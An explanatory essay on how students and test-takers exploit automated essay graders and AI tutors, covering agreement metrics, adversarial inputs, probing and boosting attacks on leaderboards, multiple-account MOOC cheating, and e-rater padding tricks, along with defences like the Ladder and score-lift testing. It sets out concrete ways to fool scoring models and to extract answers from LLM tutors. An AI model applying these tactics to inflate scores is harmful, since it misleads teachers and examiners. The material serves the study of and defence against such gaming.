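# How users exploit AI graders and tutors, and how combined AI and human checks limit it

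## What automated graders and tutors do, and how their accuracy is measured

An automated grader is software that scores a learner's answer, such as an essay, a few sentences on a science question or a minute of recorded speech. An AI tutor is software that guides a learner through a task with hints and questions, ideally without doing the task for them. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces automated grading to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 program that predicted a human's mark from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation.

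People who take tests or do homework on such software can benefit from its errors, and some look for answers that score higher than they deserve or for ways to make a tutor reveal the solution. What they can find depends a good deal on how the software works.

### Three kinds of grader

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) uses a biology question that asks high-school students to explain why a man with anaemia, who has too few red blood cells, finds exercise hard. The rubric (the written criteria for scoring) lists ten parts of a full explanation, each either present or absent, so marks run from 0 to 10. One part is a reference to a change in the rate or amount of energy production. Suppose a student writes: "He has fewer red blood cells, so less oxygen reaches his muscles and he gets tired." A human marker would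 presumably credit the point about oxygen but not the one about energy, because the student doesn't mention energy production.

A feature engine, the oldest kind of grader, turns this answer into a list of numbers: sixteen words, one sentence, one comma, no misspellings. Modern engines compute hundreds of these features, some of them meant to stand in for qualities like clarity. Palermo's *A Gentle Introduction to Automated Scoring* describes how the testing company Measurement Incorporated sets up its engine. Professional markers score 1,500 to 2,000 answers to the question, the software computes the features, and a statistical procedure finds the combination that best predicts the markers' scores. The company then checks the formula on 300 answers that it had held back. After that, the formula scores the anaemia answer from its numbers. Changing "less oxygen" to "more oxygen" would leave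 the length, comma and spelling the same, so the score would change only if another feature detected the different word. Zhang's *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (2013), written for the testing organisation ETS, listed factual correctness, argument and creativity among the things that these engines were poorly suited to judge.

Fine-tuned models don't use the hand-picked features. Developers take a neural network such as BERT, already trained on a large amount of text, and train it further on human-scored answers until its outputs match the human scores. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues did this with answers from 669 students, training twenty yes-or-no classifiers, one for each rubric point on two questions. The anaemia answer goes through ten of them, and its mark is the number of yeses. The classifier for the energy point was fine-tuned only on several hundred answers that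 an expert had marked yes or no, and it contains no definition of energy production. For essays, one network usually produces one overall score. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) trained a network on 15,528 school essays to output a number between 1 and 6.

The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* (2019) points out that neither a feature engine nor a fine-tuned model applies the rubric the way a trained marker does. It adds that a grader trained on one question often does poorly on the next, so each question needs its own research project.

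A large language model, such as GPT or Claude, can grade directly from the rubric. In the biology study, the prompt for the energy point contains instructions to act as an expert in biology assessment, consider only what the student wrote about energy, and score whether the point is there. Ten marked answers follow as examples, five with the point and five without. The student's answer is then added to the same text as the instructions, and the model returns a one or a zero. The researchers ran every prompt three times and took the majority result. The model needs no retraining, so a teacher needs only a rubric and a handful of marked answers instead of several hundred.

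In this study, the models agreed less closely with a human expert on the anaemia question than a second expert did. On average, the second expert differed from the first on 0.29 of the ten rubric points per answer, the fine-tuned model on 0.88, GPT-5.2 on 1.42 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 3.86. On a related question about smoking, however, Claude was the best of the language models, at 0.91. The GPT models did well on answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong. On half-right answers, with four to seven points present, their average error was nearly always more than two points.

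This evidence is limited because the study covered only two biology questions and reused prompts that the researchers' colleagues had written for an older model, GPT-4o. But the direction of the result matches other findings. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results on ten short-answer questions and found that GPT-style models agreed with human markers less closely than BERT-style models did. Hardy considers the direction of that difference reliable, but not its size.

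### Two kinds of tutor

A rule-based tutor stores a worked solution to each problem. For 3x + 5 = 20, for example, its developers write out the solution steps, the mistakes students tend to make, and a short series of hints for each step. The program compares each line the student types with the stored steps. Clicking the hint button shows the next hint in a fixed order. The first hint is to subtract something from both sides, the second is to subtract 5, and the last, in many systems, is the resulting line, 3x = 15. Whatever students type, they can get only the hints that the developers prepared.

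A tutor built on a language model has no such script. Its developers instruct the model, roughly, to ask questions, respond to the student's reasoning and hold back the solution, and the model composes each reply from those instructions and the conversation so far. Khanmigo, the tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, works in this conversational way. It now prompts students to explain how they arrived at an answer, according to Khan in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*. A school superintendent quoted by WSB-TV was pleased that pupils could get help with homework at home and "it won't give them the answer". That describes how the tutor usually behaves, but the model can generally work out the solution, and often little more than an instruction stops it from including the solution in its reply.

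### Where they are in use

Texas's education agency has scored open-ended answers on the state's school tests, known as STAAR, by computer since December 2023, with humans reviewing at least a quarter of them, as Texas Public Radio (2026) reports. STAAR results feed into the A-to-F ratings of schools and districts. To develop the system, the agency collected 3,000 answers and put them through two rounds of human scoring. It hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the year after, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The engine is not a chatbot with a rubric. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state on its testing, says in Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* that it is "absolutely not the case" that officials casually put answers into ChatGPT, as people imagine.

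Usage figures for tutors are less reliable. Khan Academy's *Imagine a world where every learner thrives* reports 2.0 million Khanmigo users for the 2024–25 school year, but this includes everyone who had access at any point, whether or not they used it. The same page reports that 104.9 million people used Khan Academy as a whole that year.

### Measuring agreement

To find out how accurate a grader is, developers compare its scores with human scores for the same answers. Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the two are identical. It is easy to understand, but it treats a miss by one point and a miss by four as the same thing. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it ignores whether they are the same scores. The standard measure in the field is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises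 large gaps more than small ones. Ghazawi and Simpson (2025), in *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?*, give it in the usual form, which amounts to

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here N is the number of possible scores, and O with subscripts i and j is the number of answers that the human scored i and the grader scored j. E is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated but each score stayed as common as it is now. The weight w grows with the square of the gap between the two scores. Its denominator appears in both the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels, so in practice one can just add up the squared gaps.

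Take eight invented answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with one human marker and three graders.

| Answer | Human | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Exact agreement** | | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| **Correlation** | | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
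| **Kappa** | | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Grader A misses the human's score on two of the eight answers, by one point each time, so its squared gaps add up to 2. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the human's eight scores with each of the grader's eight. The squared gaps over those 64 pairs total 128, and dividing by the eight answers gives 16. Kappa is then 1 − 2/16, or 0.88. Grader B also gets six of the eight right, but it misses the other two by three points each. Its squared gaps add up to 18 against a chance figure of 20, so its kappa is only 0.10.

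Grader C adds a point to everything. Its correlation with the human is perfect and it has not got a single score right. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that shows what kappa does with a case like this:

$$\kappa \approx r \cdot \frac{2\sigma_g\sigma_h}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_h^2+(\mu_g-\mu_h)^2}$$

where r is the correlation, and the σs and μs are the standard deviations and means of the grader's and the human's scores. For Grader C both variances are 1.25 and the means lie one point apart, so the fraction is 2.5/3.5 and kappa is 0.71. Li and colleagues cite 0.70 as the preferred level of kappa between automated and human scoring. A grader that overmarks every answer by a point can clear it.

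Kappa can also be misleadingly high or low when most scores are close together, so *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports it alongside the share of scores that fall within one point of each other. The quadratic penalty is a convention, and *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out that it may not match what a gap between two scores means in the rubric.

Li and colleagues collected 65 studies of essay scoring by large language models, with kappas ranging from 0.00 to 0.97. Within a single study, kappas ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompting strategy and the dataset. Asking how accurately language models grade therefore makes little sense without naming the model, the prompt and the task.

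Claims that a grader matches human markers also need some care. On a much-used collection of American school essays, Uto's BERT grader averaged a kappa of 0.752, and the two human markers agreed with each other at 0.754. That looks like a tie. But Uto compared the grader with the two humans' combined score, which contains less random error than either human's score alone. By Uto's estimate a grader exactly as error-prone as one human marker would reach 0.805 on that comparison, and a perfect one 0.926. (A stronger model has reported 0.817, on slightly different target scores.)

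Researchers ordinarily compute exact agreement, correlation and kappa on students' good-faith answers, not on answers chosen to mislead a grader. For gaming, this matters more than anything else the three measures have in common, because an average over ordinary answers doesn't limit how much a person can gain by searching for answers the grader misjudges. Ravindran and Choi's grader reached a kappa of 0.87 on 10,356 good-faith essays, but they warn that this sort of accuracy does not guarantee resilience against answers designed to fool it.

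### What counts as gaming

Testing specialists call the skill or knowledge a test is meant to measure its construct. Gaming is raising a score, or getting through a task, by means other than that skill or knowledge, so whether a trick counts as gaming depends partly on the test. Palermo argues that gaming is unlikely to be a significant threat, partly because a student who can write syntactically complex but false prose must already be a sophisticated writer. That argument is reasonable for a test of sentence construction, because the student has shown the skill being tested. But the anaemia question is meant to test whether students understand how the body gets its energy, so a fluent but false answer that scores well is gaming, however good the writer is.

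Ravindran and Choi use the narrower term "adversarial input" for any change to an essay's text designed to fool a scoring system into giving an inflated score. Gaming also includes writing for the automated grader from the start, and clicking through a tutor's hints until the solution appears.

Copying, impersonation and having an AI write the work fall outside the subject because the grader may still score the text correctly. An essay by a hired writer can deserve its high score even though the candidate didn't write it. The remedies are identity checks, supervision and plagiarism detection rather than better scoring. Templates, which are memorised texts with gaps that a candidate fills in to suit the question, are a borderline case, since the words often come from someone else. They count as gaming because the score wrongly credits the candidate with a command of the language that the memorised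 part does not demonstrate.

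## Why a low average error does not limit what a prober can gain

A grader's average error on honest answers matters little to a prober, someone who tries inputs to learn where the grader fails. A prober wants the answer with the largest error in their favour, as long as the gain is worth the effort of finding and writing it.

### The average and the largest error

Suppose 10,000 people take a test scored from 1 to 6, and 100 of them learn a trick that adds 2 points to their scores. Their 200 extra points raise the mean by only 0.02, which nobody looking at the year's averages would notice, even though each of the 100 gained two-fifths of the scale's range.

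Kappa hardly changes either. A 2-point error has a squared gap of 4, so the hundred answers add 400 to the sum of squared gaps, or 0.04 per answer across the whole set. If the human and automated scores both have a standard deviation of one point, the chance figure in the denominator is about 2 per answer, and kappa falls by about 0.02. A grader like Ravindran and Choi's would go from 0.87 to 0.85. Kappa falls even this much only if the developer includes the hundred answers in the check and has people mark them. A developer who measures kappa before launch, when nobody has learned the trick, sees no fall.

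In symbols, let g(x) be the grader's score for an answer x. The prober chooses from R, the set of all answers they are able to produce, and ends up with

$$\max_{x \in R}\,\bigl[g(x) - \text{cost}(x)\bigr]$$

If no honest user would write a particular answer, no grading error on it, however large, affects the average. The grader could give such an answer full marks when it deserves none, and the average error would not change.

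It also matters whether the prober can predict the error. Suppose a test has 25 short answers, and the grader's error on each is random, with a standard deviation of one point. These errors mostly cancel, so the candidate's expected gain is zero, and the standard deviation of the total is 5 points (the square root of 25). Now suppose a certain kind of answer always gets half a point too much. A candidate who knows this and gives that kind of answer every time gains 12.5 points. With 100 questions, the random errors would have a standard deviation of 10 points, while the predictable error would add 50 points. An exploitable error is a predictable one that favours the user and that the user can produce on purpose.

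Users can also exploit random errors if they can submit repeatedly and keep the best score. If a grader's scores for one unchanged essay follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of ten submissions will be, on average, about 0.77 points above the essay's average score.

### Searching for a trick

A prober usually doesn't know in advance which answers the grader overmarks. If a share p of the tricks that someone might try succeeds, and the tries are independent, the chance that k tries include at least one success is

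$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If p is 1%, ten tries give a 10% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 63%, and three hundred give 95%. A more accurate grader may well have a lower p, but that only lengthens the search. If p is 0.1%, a 63% chance takes a thousand tries.

The independence assumption overstates the prober's chances, because variations on a failed idea tend to fail as well. A hundred versions of one trick are much less likely to include one that works than a hundred different tricks. But the tries don't have to come from one person. A hundred students who each try one idea and share the results have the same 63% chance between them.

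A developer also learns little from a short round of testing. By the same formula, if one trick in a hundred worked, a developer who tried 50 before launch would still have a 61% chance of seeing them all fail. Users will together try far more than 50.

So far each try has been a separate random draw. Someone who sees a score after every try can do much better, because each score helps them choose what to try next. Suppose a student could make 20 small changes to an essay, some of which raise the score while others lower it. There are about a million combinations, but a student who sees every score can find the best one in 21 submissions by submitting the original essay, then testing one change at a time and keeping those that help. This works if the changes affect the score independently and the scale is fine enough to register each of them. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 6, many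 of the changes wouldn't show.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a more striking version, which they call the boosting attack. Their setting is Kaggle, a platform for prediction contests. Contestants receive unlabeled items, submit guesses for the labels, and see a score on a public leaderboard. Kaggle calculates that score from some of the items and keeps the rest for the final ranking.

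The attacker never looks at the items. Where each label is either 0 or 1, the attacker submits k lists of random zeros and ones, discards every list that scores worse than half right, and combines the rest by majority vote on each item. With 4,000 hidden labels, a random list gets about 2,000 right, give or take 32. The lists the attacker keeps average about 2,025, which is only slightly better than guessing. But the mistakes in different lists are unrelated and tend to cancel in the vote, while the slight advantage adds up. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions are enough to produce a combined list that gets about 57% of the leaderboard's labels right.

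Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability two-thirds, the advantage over guessing is at least proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels. Four times as many submissions therefore give about twice the advantage. They also ran the attack on simulated data with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The public score kept improving with more submissions, but the attacker's final list did no better than random guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

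Their remedy, the Ladder, displays a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so the attacker learns nothing from most of the random lists. Under this rule the leaderboard's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log k / n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, instead of with the square root of k. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that the attack still works if the attacker opens a new account for every submission, because each account starts without a previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who adds one feature at a time to a prediction model and notes which one caused the last jump in the score. The Ladder does not stop this because it has to reveal the jumps.

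It is less clear how much of this applies to essay graders. An essay gets one coarse score, not a count over 4,000 hidden items, so the square-root formula doesn't apply. But a user can still learn a little about the hidden rule from every score, and a patient one can combine what they learn without getting better at the task. Users who could do this don't always do it. In a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 processed submissions and 200 teams, Blum and Hardt found little sign of inflated public scores. One likely reason is that the final ranking used labels nobody could probe, so inflating a public score didn't improve a team's final rank.

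An exam candidate often can't probe the real grader, because there is only one sitting and a failed trick would lower their real score. It makes more sense to search for tricks on a similar grader, such as a practice site or a language model given the published rubric. The candidate can try as many tricks there as they have patience for, with no score at risk and no examiner watching, and take only the successful ones to the exam. Some of these may fail there, since the two graders may not share the same errors. If three in ten of the tricks that work in practice also work in the exam, the candidate's first and only attempt has a 30% chance of success, compared with perhaps 1% for an untested trick.

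Keeping the scoring rule secret makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, argue that secrecy isn't a robust solution because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from the decisions it produces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, agree and add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

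### When exploiting an error pays

An exploitable error isn't necessarily worth exploiting. Ignoring scruples and attitudes to risk, it pays when

$$s\,G \;>\; \frac{C}{n} + u + c\,P$$

Here s is the chance that the trick works, and G is how much more the user gains from it than from working honestly. C is the effort of finding the trick, n is the number of users who share that effort, and u is the effort each user spends applying the trick. The chance of being caught is c, and P is the penalty, including any honest score the user forfeits. G, C, u and P must all be in the same unit, such as hours of work.

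For example, a candidate might need a certain exam score and have to study for another 200 hours to reach it honestly, so G is 200. The candidate practises offline, where one trick in a hundred works and each try takes two hours, so finding one that works takes 200 hours on average. That trick has a 30% chance of working in the exam and takes 20 hours to memorise. The candidate has a 5% chance of being caught, and a cancelled result would be as bad as losing 400 hours.

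The left side is 0.3 × 200, or 60 hours. For a candidate working alone, the right side is 200 + 20 + 20, or 240, so studying is much better. If a hundred candidates split the search, the right side drops to 2 + 20 + 20, or 42, and the trick is worthwhile for each of them. With ten sharing, the two sides are equal. Sharing matters most in this example, and candidates for the Pearson Test of English do share memorised templates. Raising the chance of being caught from 5% to 10% would increase the right side for each of the hundred to 62 hours, just enough to make the trick no longer worthwhile.

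When a student writes an optional practice essay whose score doesn't count, they want to know how good the essay is, and a trick that inflates the score makes it less informative. G is therefore zero at best, and no trick is worth using, however easy it is. But this depends on the score being worthless to the student. Suppose a teacher doesn't grade an exercise but does check that everyone has completed it. A student who can click through the hints in two minutes instead of working for fifteen saves thirteen minutes, doesn't have to search for a trick, and faces no penalty, so the ungraded exercise is a better target than the exam.

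*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives a similar condition for loan applicants. In its example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught costs 2, which includes losing the loan. If the lender detects 5% of false reports, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The model assumes that applicants know the detection rate and already know how to cheat, so it leaves out the cost of finding a way to cheat and the sharing of methods between applicants. These are serious omissions for graders, because search is often the largest cost, and a candidate who has never met anyone who got caught can only guess at c.

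Errors in the user's favour also tend to last longer than other errors, because users have a reason to appeal marks that are too low and to keep quiet about marks that are too high. Suppose a grader overmarks 100 answers and undermarks 100, and appeals lead the developer to fix 60 of the low marks. The remaining errors are 100 in users' favour and 40 against them. Complaints have fallen, so a developer who relies on them to find errors will think the grader has become more accurate, which is true for honest users.

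### What people do when attempts are cheap

The inequality implies that gaming should be common where attempts have no downside and nobody checks. The best counts come from free online courses. *Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses* (Northcutt, Ho and Chuang, 2015) covers 115 courses that Harvard and MIT ran on edX between 2012 and 2015. In most of them, a user who had submitted an answer could click a button to see the correct one. Some users opened a second account, guessed at the questions there, collected the correct answers, and submitted them from their main account. The grader scored these answers correctly, so this is closer to copying than to fooling a grader, but it still tests whether gaming is common under those conditions. The trick takes minutes to set up, works nearly every time, and can produce a certificate for a whole course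 in one sitting.

The researchers looked for pairs of accounts in which one saw an answer shortly before the other submitted it, with at least nine-tenths of the gaps under five minutes. The accounts also had to be linked by internet address, and only the one submitting the answers could have earned a certificate. To avoid accusing people in a classroom or café, the researchers excluded addresses that many accounts shared. By these strict criteria, 657 users had earned 1,237 certificates with a second account, about 1% of all certificates in the 115 courses and as many as 5% in some courses.

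One per cent is low for a trick this easy. The inequality gives the conditions under which cheating benefits the user, but it doesn't predict how many people will cheat. Many of these users presumably wanted to learn the subject, so a certificate alone was worth little to them. The strict criteria must also have missed some cases.

The share was much higher among people with many certificates. Of the 73 users with at least 20, 18 (25%) had used a second account for at least one. We would expect this if a person who has learned the method can reuse it with almost no effort, so that n in the inequality counts uses as well as users. But part of the rise is because people with more certificates had more chances to cheat, and because cheating makes it easier to collect many certificates.

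Some courses made the method harder by withholding answers until after the deadline or giving each user different numbers. Among 37 courses in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, Northcutt and colleagues found 8 suspect certificates out of 11,717 in courses where at least half the questions had such protection, and 171 out of 19,383 in the rest. The average rates per course were 0.1% and 1.2%. The courses chose their own rules, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The search also relied on clicks on the answer button, so it would have missed users who got answers from a friend or a website instead. The comparison is therefore good evidence that protection stops this method, but weak evidence about cheating overall. Protection also means that honest users no longer get immediate feedback, or that somebody has to write questions that can vary.

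Programming courses offer a different test, because many let students submit code to an automated grader as often as they like. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025) reports that students at five American community colleges made an average of 66 submissions over five projects. The standard deviation was 72, so some submitted far more often than others. *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) describes a grader that students can run on their own computers. It reports that students rerun the grader after every change to their code, and that several courses have experimented with limiting the number of attempts in a given period.

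Repeated submission isn't necessarily gaming, since a student who fixes a fault after each failed test may end up with a program that works and deserves its mark. But the student may be using the grader in place of a skill the course is meant to teach, such as testing one's own code in a software course. *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, by Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, describes this problem at the University of British Columbia. Students worked in pairs, could ask for a grade every 12 hours, and kept their best score, so a bad submission couldn't lower it. Some teams' scores went up and down as they tweaked and resubmitted, and the instructors concluded that students were "learning the grader, not learning the concepts".

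The next term, the instructors penalized careless attempts. Whenever a team's score fell from one submission to the next, the team permanently lost half of the difference, though the instructors forgave each team's worst fall. A drop from 89 to 87 would take one point off the final grade. Submissions per team fell by 48%, from 9.0 to 4.6, and the share of teams whose score ever dropped fell from 46% to 6.5%. A third of the students who said the rule had changed how they worked reported doing more of their own testing.

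The median grade slipped only from 97% to 96%, but the mean fell from 92% to 82%, so a minority of teams must have done much worse. Twelve groups reported that they had stopped at 90 to 95% rather than risk a penalty, which is far too little to explain a ten-point fall, and one group waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline. The two terms had different students, and the instructors also removed the 12-hour wait and the marks for test coverage between them. Still, the evidence that students responded to the penalty on attempts is fairly convincing. Honest students also use repeated attempts, and they face the same penalty.

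Some students do game these graders outright. A frustrated student can work out which inputs the grader uses and write a program that simply lists the right output for each one, which passes the tests without solving the problem. Challen and Nordick (2025), in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, report seeing students attempt this but don't say how many. Their system, Questioner, has supported a large introductory course for four years, with nearly 800 questions. It runs the student's program and the instructor's solution on the same random inputs and compares the results. It never rejects a program that behaves exactly like the solution, so any error it makes favours the student.

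To decide how many inputs a question needs, Questioner makes small changes to the correct solution, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and checks that the grader catches every faulty version. For a question about whether three numbers are in increasing order, 21 inputs were enough to catch all nine faulty versions. These versions resemble the mistakes of students who are trying to solve the problem. A memorised list of inputs is a different kind of wrong answer, and Challen and Nordick had to add a separate defence against it. Questioner rejects any program with far more branches than the solution needs. It sets that limit well below the number of test inputs, so a list that covers them all always has too many branches.

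### Models of people who adapt to a scoring rule

Computer scientists study this kind of behaviour as strategic classification. Hardt and colleagues model it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) the Contestant. The Contestant, whose true characteristics are x, can pretend to have characteristics y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected pretends only if doing so costs less than 2. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant correctly according to x.

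One of their examples is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books. Parents who know this can buy more. If each book costs 0.1 in the game's units, it is worth buying up to 19 books to get in but not 20, so the school can set the bar at 120. Families who started with more than 100 books will buy enough to reach it, and the others won't. The school again admits exactly the children it wanted, but families who started with 101 to 119 books now have to buy more just to get in, even though their children already qualified.

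This works because each number of books has a price that doesn't depend on who is buying. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable, and they prove that for separable costs an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule from examples. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar hardness result for rules that are only locally optimal, meaning no small change would improve them. Essays probably belong with the hard cases, because the effort of writing a particular essay depends on how well it suits the student. These results concern the worst case, though, and they don't show that any given grader is impossible to protect.

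Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming, and even when the researchers had misjudged how hard gaming was for spammers. However, the researchers simulated the gaming by calculating how a spammer ought to respond to each rule, rather than observing real spammers.

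For education, the model's main weakness is that it treats every response to the scoring rule as manipulation. A student who reads the rubric and then studies is also responding to the rule, but in a way teachers want. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore ask when a scoring rule can get people to make the effort the evaluator wants.

In their classroom example, a grade combines a test and homework. Studying raises both scores, cheating on the test raises only the test score, and copying answers raises only the homework score. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If both scores count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so a student who cares only about the grade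 will study. The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by weighting the scores sensibly, even though dishonesty is the faster way to raise either one alone.

There is a limit to this. If cheating and copying each bring 5 points an hour, a student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each. Both scores stay the same and 12 minutes are left over for raising them further. No choice of weights can make studying worthwhile now. Write the hourly gains from studying as $a_T$ on the test and $a_W$ on the homework, and the gains from cheating and copying as $b_T$ and $b_W$. The teacher can induce the student to spend all their effort on studying exactly when

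$$\frac{a_T}{b_T}+\frac{a_W}{b_W}\;\ge\;1$$

The sum is 4/3 when the gains from dishonesty are 3, and 4/5 when they are 5. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a version for any number of activities and scores. They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows all these exchange rates and that students know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who don't fully understand the rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan also leave out any chance of being caught. Under their assumptions, the result gives a reason to score the same skill in more than one way, provided that no single trick raises all the scores. If one trick added 3 points an hour to both the test and the homework, 40 minutes of it would replace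 an hour of study, and the second score wouldn't prevent this. The same is true of two graders that overmark the same kind of answer. The evaluator would then have to make the trick less rewarding, for example by adding a check that it fails or a penalty for using it.

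## Exploiting the text features that scoring engines reward

Ellis Page, who created Project Essay Grade, openly acknowledged that the features it counted were only stand-ins for good writing. He had no way to measure diction, for example, so he proposed counting the share of words missing from a list of common ones (Perelman, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, 2020). Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring who used to direct writing programs at MIT, argues that the field has hardly moved on from Page's approach.

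Perelman's main example is e-rater, the essay-scoring engine that ETS uses. In the GRE, the American admissions test for graduate school, e-rater scores each essay alongside a human marker. The version Perelman describes measured vocabulary by how rare the words were and their average length. It measured organisation and development by the number of sections in the essay (roughly its paragraphs) and their average length.

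Stand-ins like these work on honest essays because they correlate with quality. Suppose each extra hundred words in an honest essay goes with an extra half point from human markers, because better writers write more in the time allowed. The statistical procedure will then award half a point per hundred words. A student who writes 300 words and pastes them in a second time gains a point and a half, although the essay is no better. The engine's weight for length was correct only for people who weren't trying to exploit it.

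### Inviting people to trick e-rater

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, asked experts in writing, computational linguistics and related fields to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human markers scored the same essays, and the gap between their scores and e-rater's showed whether a trick had worked. The human markers mostly agreed with each other, scoring within a point of one another 92% of the time.

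The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. They could inflate scores by repeating the same paragraphs over and over, varying the sentence structure, adding phrases that signal the steps of an argument, or using sophisticated vocabulary. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might misjudge essays if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test.

The study shows what people who knew a lot about writing or software could do without an exam time limit. It doesn't show how often candidates did any of this. But it led to a fix. In a short 2014 account, Powers and colleagues report that later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human markers.

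Sophisticated vocabulary is harder to flag, because good writers use it too. In 2014, Bejar and colleagues at ETS tested this tactic on its own, using a program that replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that between 80 and 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman objects that 5% is very little, only ten words in a 200-word essay, which seems fair. The experiment is good evidence that adding a few rare words achieves little, but it didn't test the effect of adding many.

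### Measuring what a trick is worth

In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) developed a test that measures how much each trick adds to an ordinary student's score, which inviting experts to find tricks doesn't do. Both are among the inventors of an ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), which describes the procedure in detail.

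The tester takes a large set of real answers to one question and records the engine's scores. A program then changes every answer in a way that adds no content, for example by repeating the whole answer or by appending words copied from the question. The engine scores the changed answers, and the tester works out the average rise. If g is the engine's score, t the change and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the answers, the score lift is

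$$L(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[g(t(x_i))-g(x_i)\bigr]$$

Nobody has to mark the changed answers by hand, because the change can't have improved them. The tester can therefore try many tricks and combinations of tricks with almost no effort, and look for the combination that raises scores the most.

The patent reports such a search for three engines on ten questions. The program repeated each answer up to two extra times, added up to 30 words from the question, and added up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. Its settings allowed 54 combinations, including no change. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised one engine's scores by more than a point on average. The questions appear to come from a public contest in short-answer scoring, where those four were scored from 0 to 2, so the rise was more than half the scale. Answers that already had full marks presumably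 couldn't rise, so the weaker ones must have gained even more.

Single tricks raised scores much less. Two extra repetitions added only 0.18 points for the most vulnerable engine and less for the other two. All three engines gave some credit for random words from the question. Cahill and colleagues, summarising Higgins and Heilman's article, add that nobody could have predicted an engine's weakness from its design alone. A school system that buys an engine would therefore have to run the test or ask the vendor for the results.

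The test covers only the tricks that someone thought to list, so the largest score increase it finds is a lower limit on what a determined user could gain. As a simple defence against padding, the patent also proposes flagging any answer whose length is more than four standard deviations above the average, but this misses padded answers that fall just below the threshold.

### BABEL and the reply from ETS

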